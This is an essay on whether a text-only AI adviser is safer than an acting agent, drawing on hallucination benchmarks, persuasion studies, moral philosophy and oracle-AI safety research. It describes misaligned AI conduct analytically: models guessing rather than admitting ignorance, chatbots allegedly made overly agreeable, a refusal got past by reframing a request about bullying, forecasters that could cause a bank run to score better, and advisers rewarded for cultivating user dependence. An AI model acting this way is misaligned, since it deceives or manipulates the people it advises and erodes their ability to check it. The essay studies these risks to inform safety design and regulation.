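An adviser that makes mistakes can still be useful if it admits when it is unsure. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of this by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. One asks how much heat a ton of coal coke gives off, to one decimal place. The models can't look anything up, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then marks each answer as correct,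 partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If i, p and a are the numbers of incorrect answers, partially correct answers and questions not attempted,

hallucination rate = i / (i + p + a).

A rate of 50 percent means that, of the questions a model failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to half when it could have said that it didn't know. It doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are wrong.

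The rates of leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The approximate figures in the table are derived from these published scores.

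| Model | Correct (% of all questions) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong (% of all questions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | about 57 | about 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | 50 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4 | about 2 |

Fable has the highest rate in the table, but it gives fewer wrong answers than Opus because it gets so many questions right. If the owner counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −k, Fable scores 79 − 12k per hundred questions and Carbon scores 58 − 5k. The scores are equal at k = 3, so she should choose Fable when k is lower, as in a pub quiz, and Carbon when k is higher, as when a mistake could flood the kitchen.

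None of these models has a body, so the lack of one can't explain why some guess so much more than others. The rate varies even within a single model. Carbon's falls from 11 percent at high effort to 4 percent at medium. The amount a model knows doesn't explain the spread either. In 2025 GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81 percent and Grok 4's was 64 percent.

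Training is a likelier explanation. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing never does worse than leaving a blank. If a wrong answer loses a point, the guess earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive only when p is more than one half. Jackson and colleagues follow earlier research in blaming tests of the first kind for encouraging overconfidence during the later stages of training. The companies haven't disclosed enough for outsiders to confirm that this accounts for the differences between their models.

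A low rate is not enough to show that a model knows its limits, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that, on an earlier version of the test, Argon guessed far less than GPT-6 Astra but also gave fewer correct answers than Argon's predecessor. Carbon, however, was right on more than nine in ten of the questions it attempted, leaving aside partially correct answers, so it must have some way of telling which ones it can answer.

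But the test covers only one kind of ignorance. Its questions are supposed to include everything needed to answer them, whereas the owner didn't mention that her tap had a single lever when she asked hers. An adviser might know exactly which facts about coke it has forgotten and still not notice that she left something out.

Declining to answer doesn't always take understanding. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a system for answering questions about a company's data. A language model works out what the user wants to know and shows her the question to confirm. An ordinary program then looks up the answer, rejecting any question that doesn't fit a fixed set of forms. The program can't invent a figure, even though it understands nothing. Such a system could tell a plumber how many washers are in the warehouse, but it couldn't help him with an unfamiliar leak, because it can only handle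 kinds of question that someone has anticipated.

### Who answers for the advice?

When a plumber tells a homeowner "Trust me, it's clockwise", she gives her word as well as information. If she is wrong and the kitchen floods, the homeowner can hold her responsible. The philosopher Richard Moran argues that giving one's word distinguishes telling someone something from merely giving them evidence.

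An AI system probably cannot give its word. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He was writing about understanding, and thought that much of what people say makes sense only to someone who cares how life turns out, which is close to the enactivists' view. His remark applies even more directly to vouching, because a promise to stand by one's advice means little from something that loses nothing when the advice is wrong.

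Because the plumber cares, she is careful not to flood a kitchen or lose a customer. Other things can make an AI adviser careful, including good training and a developer that fears being sued. If the plumber does flood the kitchen, she can also apologise and mean it, and she will pay for the floor. An AI adviser can write an apology, but its developer would have to pay.

Neither job depends on whether the adviser understands plumbing. A system could understand valves perfectly and still be unable to compensate anyone, and a manufacturer can take responsibility for its thermometers even though they understand nothing.

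Recent lawsuits over harmful advice accordingly target the company. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. OpenAI says it has built in protections such as parental controls and will keep strengthening them. Florida had already sued in June, and EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) notes that the state's suit also names the company's chief executive.

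The *Winters Complaint* (2026), a private suit, alleges that a man asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin and whether he should go to hospital. According to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that the tenderness was "not something dangerous", and he had a medical emergency a few hours later.

The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws, and their allegations don't depend on whether ChatGPT understands anything. They accuse OpenAI of making it overly agreeable and having it simulate compassion so that people would trust it. If that is true, users were harmed partly by a false impression that ChatGPT cared about them. So wrongly believing that an adviser cares can matter a great deal to the person advised, even if caring would not improve the advice.

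### Asking what is right

The owner discovers that her leak has stained her downstairs neighbour's ceiling. He blames the roof and is about to pay a roofer. She asks the adviser whether she has to tell him, and it says yes. Many philosophers think something is missing when a person accepts a moral judgement on trust, even if she has good reason to trust it.

Alison Hills made an influential case for this in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). In her example, Eleanor comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend tells her so. Hills allows that Eleanor may know it is wrong. But understanding why it is wrong would require several abilities that Eleanor may lack, such as explaining it in her own words and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. Hills's argument goes roughly as follows:

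1. A good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. Someone who simply accepts a verdict may not grasp those reasons.
3. Therefore people should try to understand moral questions for themselves, and usually have good reason not to settle for a verdict.

Paulina Sliwa replied in 2012 that people often ask their friends for moral advice and that there is nothing wrong with this. Someone who suspects her own interests are distorting her judgement may ask because she wants to do right. The owner is in that position, since she could have to pay for a ceiling if she owns up.

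David Enoch added an argument from risk in 2014. Suppose the owner's own judgement on such questions is right 70 percent of the time and the adviser's 90 percent. If she insists on following her own judgement, she raises the chance of wronging her neighbour from 10 to 30 percent. It seems self-indulgent to make him bear that risk for the sake of her moral development. Hills could answer that the owner should tell him now and think about the reasons later, which seems right when the matter is urgent.

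Hills is concerned with the understanding of the person advised. The adviser might supply that understanding without having it, much as Stella supplied knowledge she lacked. If the adviser points out that the neighbour is about to spend money because of something the owner is hiding, the owner can see for herself why she should speak up. A wise friend who only says "Tell him" does less to help her understand why.

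But it is harder to trust a source of moral advice just because it is reliable. The owner can tell that the plumbing advice worked because the dripping stops. Sarah McGrath points out that moral questions offer no comparable independent check, so nobody can count how often an adviser has been right. Enoch's assumed 90 percent would therefore be hard to measure. The owner has to weigh the reasons herself, which supports Hills's conclusion even for people who don't share Hills's view of what makes a person good. She should also be wary, because a fluent model can also produce persuasive reasons for keeping quiet.

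### Acting through someone else

So far, we have treated whether the advice works and what the adviser's internal states are about as separate questions. Success semantics, a theory that goes back to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, connects them. In 1927 Ramsey considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. He suggested that the chicken's belief that such caterpillars are poisonous might consist in actions that are useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous.

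J. T. Whyte developed the idea in "Success Semantics" (1990). On his account, a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that the actions it leads to will satisfy the desires behind them. The owner's belief about her valve shows how this works:

| What she wants | What she does | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| The water off | Turns the valve clockwise | If clockwise closes the valve |
| The water on | Turns the valve anticlockwise | If clockwise closes the valve |

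The desires and the actions differ, but the condition for success is the same, so that condition is what she believes. Robert Brandom objected in 1994 that an action can fail even when the belief behind it is true, for example because the handle snaps off. A defender can reply that success depends on all the owner's beliefs together, including an unspoken one that nothing will get in the way, but it is debatable whether people have such a belief.

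The theory seems to favour the pointing requirement, because it ties what a belief is about to what the believer does. The text-only adviser only produces text. If that is its action and its goal is to please the reader, its internal state would be about which answers please people, not about valves.

The owner's actions might fill the gap. She wants something and acts to get it, guided by the adviser's state. If she wants the water off, that state leads the adviser to write "clockwise", and if she wants it back on, "anticlockwise". Both instructions work only if clockwise closes the valve, as in the table.

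A printed manual also guides people's hands, and nobody thinks it has beliefs. But a manual's reader has to work out which instruction serves her purpose, while the adviser does some of that work for her. A harder problem arises if the owner mixes up her directions. When the adviser writes "clockwise", she turns the valve anticlockwise, and succeeds only if that closes it. Her mistake would then reverse the content of the adviser's state. To avoid this, the theory has to count only users who understand the words correctly, so part of the content of the adviser's states depends on other people's understanding.

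It also matters whether the owner's success affects the adviser. If she fixes the tap and closes the conversation, nothing in the model changes. If she reports that the tap is still dripping, the next answer changes, and developers could train the model on whether repairs worked. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory relies on similar feedback. With such feedback, the owner's actions can plausibly help make it the case that the adviser's states are about valves. Her actions don't show that the adviser has beliefs, because on Whyte's account beliefs work together with desires, and the desire to stop the leak is the owner's.

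Success semantics therefore gives only limited support to the pointing requirement. It implies that somebody has to act on the valve, but it allows that person to be the one who asked for advice.

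## Is an AI safer because it only advises?

A text-only adviser can cause harm through the people who follow its advice. It can't turn a valve, but the owner of the tap can do so on its recommendation. People who consider the adviser harmless because it can't act, or because they doubt it understands what a valve is, overlook this.

### Harmless because it doesn't understand?

If the adviser tells the owner to undo the nut before shutting off the water, and she does, the kitchen floods whether or not the adviser understands what a nut is. The same would happen if she followed a misprinted manual. If anything, a poor grasp of plumbing makes the adviser more likely to make such a mistake.

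Words can also change what people believe, and researchers can measure this without deciding whether the system producing the words understands them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models talked with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for it. Averaged across conditions, the conversations shifted opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

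Models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, but these instructions also made some models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o followed them, 62 percent of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling another model to make things up didn't increase its persuasiveness.

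Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small text-only model, shifted opinions by about 6 points on its own. When a second model, a version of GPT-4o, chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the shift rose to about 9 points, as much as a 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), newer models competed with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the models shifted opinions 4.6 points further. After extra coaching, the debaters matched a model only when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, professional fundraisers raised an extra 6.6 pence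 per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised an extra 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers found no lasting effect on donations. The participants were paid volunteers whose political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long arguing with a chatbot about policy in their own time. The researchers had also told the models to persuade, which isn't an ordinary adviser's job. So although the experiments don't show that advisers are changing people's politics, they do show that a system that can't find a hospital can still change someone's mind about hospitals.

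### Harmless because it can't act?

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discuss "oracle AI", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. They consider systems that are more intelligent than people and may have flawed aims. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes his example of Google Maps, which doesn't try to maximise anything but plans routes far better than he can. *Tools versus agents* gives his definitions, in which both kinds of system calculate which action would best achieve some result. A tool then explains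 that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. If someone asks how to prevent human suffering, the system might find two plans, curing all diseases and killing everyone. A tool would display both, and the person could reject the second.

But people can reject only what they recognise as bad, and a dangerous plan might look like a plan for curing diseases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* and called such tools "planning Oracles". The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, and that people could misuse even a safe oracle.

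Karnofsky was still right that the extra step matters. The owner of the tap can refuse an instruction, check it against a manual, or wait for a plumber. Suppose one instruction in a thousand would cause a flood, and users catch nine out of ten of these before acting on them. For every million instructions, an agent that carried them out itself would cause 1,000 floods, while an adviser would cause 100.

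How much protection people get from limiting an AI to advice depends on whether they can recognise a bad instruction and have time to stop it. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people thought it had made things up. Someone with water pouring through the ceiling has little time to check the advice. An agent that asks permission before every step protects people about as well as an adviser does, as long as they read the requests.

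A person who wants to do harm can get around a refusal. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 how to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. When they then said they suspected a coworker of trying to do this to them and asked what tactics to expect, it gave a list that a bully could use just as well.

They also describe a game in which two rivals each search one of two places for treasure, and share it if both choose correctly. With no information, each can expect half the treasure. If an AI tells only one of them, the defender, where the treasure is, she can expect three quarters of it, because her rival still guesses wrong half the time. If the AI tells both, her expected share returns to half.

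An adviser can sometimes help only the defender, by speaking only when the news favours her. But Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of contests with one winner and one loser, public advice that always lets the defender find her best strategy also lets a capable attacker find his. Developers can avoid this problem by vetting users, as some already do when they first release a powerful model.

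### A forecast that makes itself true

Even an honest adviser with well-meaning users can bring about what it predicts. Suppose all of a bank's customers read an AI system's forecast of a bank run, in which so many people take out their money that the bank fails. If the forecast is below 30 percent, they stay calm and the true chance of a run is 5 percent. If it is 30 percent or higher, many of them hurry to withdraw their money, and the true chance is 90 percent.

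| Forecast (%) | True chance after people read it (%) | Does the forecast match? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 20 | 5 | No |
| 50 | 90 | No |
| 90 | 90 | Yes |

Forecasts of 5 and 90 percent are both self-consistent, meaning that each stays correct after people read it. Nothing about the bank determines which one the system should give, so the system's choice largely decides whether the bank survives.

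Rewarding accuracy doesn't solve this. A common way to score a forecast is to count a run as 1 and no run as 0, and square the difference between the forecast and the result. If a forecast q equals the true chance, its average error is

q(1 − q).

The average error is 0.0475 for a forecast of 5 percent and 0.09 for 90 percent, so a system that minimised its error would choose the calming forecast. But if a high forecast made a run 98 percent likely, forecasting 98 percent would have an average error of 0.0196, and the system would score better by causing the run. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI that maximised its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

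One suggestion is to ask how likely a bank run would be if nobody saw the forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people do see the forecast, so the answer describes a situation that doesn't occur. For example, if the chance of a run is 20 percent without a forecast, announcing that figure could calm people enough to lower the chance to 5 percent.

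### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is why people ask for them. What he wants to remove is the forecaster's choice between self-consistent answers. He proposes that it report a set of probabilities, C, that satisfies

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Here f(C′) is the true chance of the event after people hear the answer C′, and an empty C′ stands for no forecast. The equation means that the answer contains exactly the chances that would result if people acted on all or any part of it. If several sets satisfy the equation, the forecaster must report the smallest.

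Heitzig suggests answering simple questions with an interval, which fills in any gaps between the values. In a case like the bank's, the forecaster starts with what the chance would be without a forecast, then works out what it would become if it announced that number. It repeats this with each new number until the number stops changing. The answer is the interval between the first number and the last. For the bank, the first number is 20 percent. Announcing 20 percent would lower the chance to 5 percent, and announcing 5 percent would leave it there, so the forecaster reports "between 5 and 20 percent". Customers stay calm, and the true chance is 5 percent.

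The rule does worse with a shakier bank. If the chance of a run is 40 percent without a forecast, announcing 40 raises it to 90. The forecaster therefore reports "between 40 and 90 percent" and probably sets off a run, although a forecast of 5 percent would have been self-consistent and would probably have saved the bank. Heitzig also describes a more even-handed rule that includes every self-consistent number and would give "between 5 and 90 percent" for both banks. He leaves open which rule is better.

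Either rule would stop the forecaster from favouring an outcome, as Heitzig intended. But the outcome can still be bad, and the people who choose the rule gain some of the influence the forecaster had.

### An adviser without goals

Bengio and colleagues want developers to build advisers that have no goals. They argue that an AI agent is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. Their proposed adviser, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence but output only probabilities. One part would propose theories to explain the data, and another would use them to calculate how likely an answer is to be true. Such a system could predict a burglar's actions without sharing the burglar's goals.

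Bengio and colleagues argue that understanding is safer than acting. They therefore hope to get safety from an adviser that understands the world extremely well, whereas some people find it reassuring that an adviser doesn't understand.

They admit that an adviser still affects the world through its users and might be able to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. A user could also turn it into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do next and then carries out the answer.

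A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives a more formal argument about the part that estimates probabilities, the Predictor. Most of its training data would record who made a claim. Instead of "the valve is shut", the data would contain "a plumber wrote that the valve is shut", and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether the valve really is shut. This should lead it to explain people's lies and ambitions without imitating them. Developers would also never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people read its predictions. A separate check, which itself relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm, would block answers that seemed too dangerous. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

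1. To get a seriously harmful plan past the check, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in many answers, in a coordinated way.
2. Very few possible Predictors would do this, even among those that fit the training data equally well.
3. Training doesn't favour those few, because it ignores the consequences of predictions.
4. Therefore training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

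The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. To take invented figures, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The result depends on the assumption that both numbers are small, which the paper gives reasons to expect.

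Step 2 seems plausible if errors are independent. If a plan required 30 underestimates, each with a one in ten chance, the probability of all 30 would be one in 10³⁰. But one false belief, such as that a certain chemical is safe, could produce all 30 at once. Bengio and colleagues can reply that their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes like this one, but the chemical would still poison people. The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse or agents that someone builds using the Predictor. And the paper specifies what the data labelling must achieve but doesn't give a finished method.

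For self-fulfilling forecasts, the paper proposes that a separate program choose among the self-consistent answers using written rules that people can inspect. A rule that preferred the less harmful answer would pick 5 percent for both banks. This is a better result for the shakier bank than Heitzig's rule gives, but somebody has to define harm, and the program has to predict it correctly.

The argument also assumes that the Predictor's sentences are about the right things. A well-judged probability for "the valve is shut" doesn't make anyone safer if the sentence isn't about the valve. The paper relies on the broader pattern of evidence to fix what such sentences mean. Newman's objection suggests that the pattern alone can't do this, so the causal history of the words or the measurements in the data would have to help. Neither requires the Predictor to be able to point to a valve.

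### How reliance grows

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that being free to ignore an adviser in any single exchange doesn't guarantee safety over the whole relationship. His example is a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't work out the route by herself. She still wants to go to the same places, but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

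In Oberman's model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it changes to

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how much the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose developers reward the adviser for users' approval, and reliance doesn't fade during a session. A message that encourages dependence is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it earns 0.1 less approval now. But it raises ε from 0 to 0.01, and because people who rely on an adviser question it less, every later message earns 0.01 more. If each round counts 5 percent less than the one before, the total gain over the next n rounds is

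0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

With 14 rounds to come, encouraging dependence gains the adviser about 0.097, less than the 0.1 it loses by doing so. With 15 to come, the gain is about 0.102, which exceeds the loss. The adviser's best policy is therefore to give plain answers throughout a session of 15 rounds but to start building reliance in a session of 16, even though its capabilities are the same in both.

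A safety check at launch would miss this, because reliance is still low and no single message does much harm. Oberman shows that enforcing a limit on ε would cap the control a person can lose from then on, and that resetting the relationship often enough would remove the incentive to build reliance. Neither would undo the effects of advice she has already followed, and both would make the adviser less useful. The reset, which Oberman describes as a memory wipe, also seems less reliable in practice than in the model, because deleting the adviser's record of the driver doesn't delete her habit of following its advice. Oberman accepts that a trusting user may rely on the adviser heavily from the start of each session.

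Oberman chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so they aren't predictions of when real advisers will start to encourage dependence. In the model, people either do what the adviser recommends or do what they would have done anyway. This leaves out what people learn from the advice. An owner who learns from the adviser why the water has to be off may need less help next time. The model also leaves out the loss of skill through disuse, which could happen even if the adviser had no incentive to encourage dependence. An adviser of the kind that Bengio and colleagues propose would have no reason to seek approval, but a driver who relied on it for directions could still forget how to find her way.

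### What a pointing test can tell a regulator

Regulators and developers have some reason to test whether a system can pick out objects and handle them. A system that chooses the wrong bottle from a shelf shouldn't control a robot in a hospital pharmacy. Being able to choose the right bottle and pour from it also lets a system do more without human help, whether the task is useful or harmful.

The pointing test is much less informative about the safety of advice, because the user can do the looking and handling. A system that fails the test could still frighten a bank's customers or help a bully. So someone can accept the pointing requirement, deny that the text-only adviser understands anything about valves, and still want strict rules for it. Similarly, the states suing OpenAI don't need to settle what ChatGPT understands.

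A text-only program can also be an agent. It could, for example, move millions of pounds through a bank's payment system without being able to recognise physical money. A rule that exempted systems without cameras or arms would miss such a program.

To judge the risk from an adviser, regulators need to know whether its users can spot a bad instruction in time, whether they can undo the result, and how many other people are getting the same advice. They can't learn this by testing the model alone. A developer could have people repair taps in a workshop where a flood does no damage, include some wrong instructions, and count how many they follow. Repeating the test after the same people had used the adviser for six months would show whether they had stopped checking its instructions.
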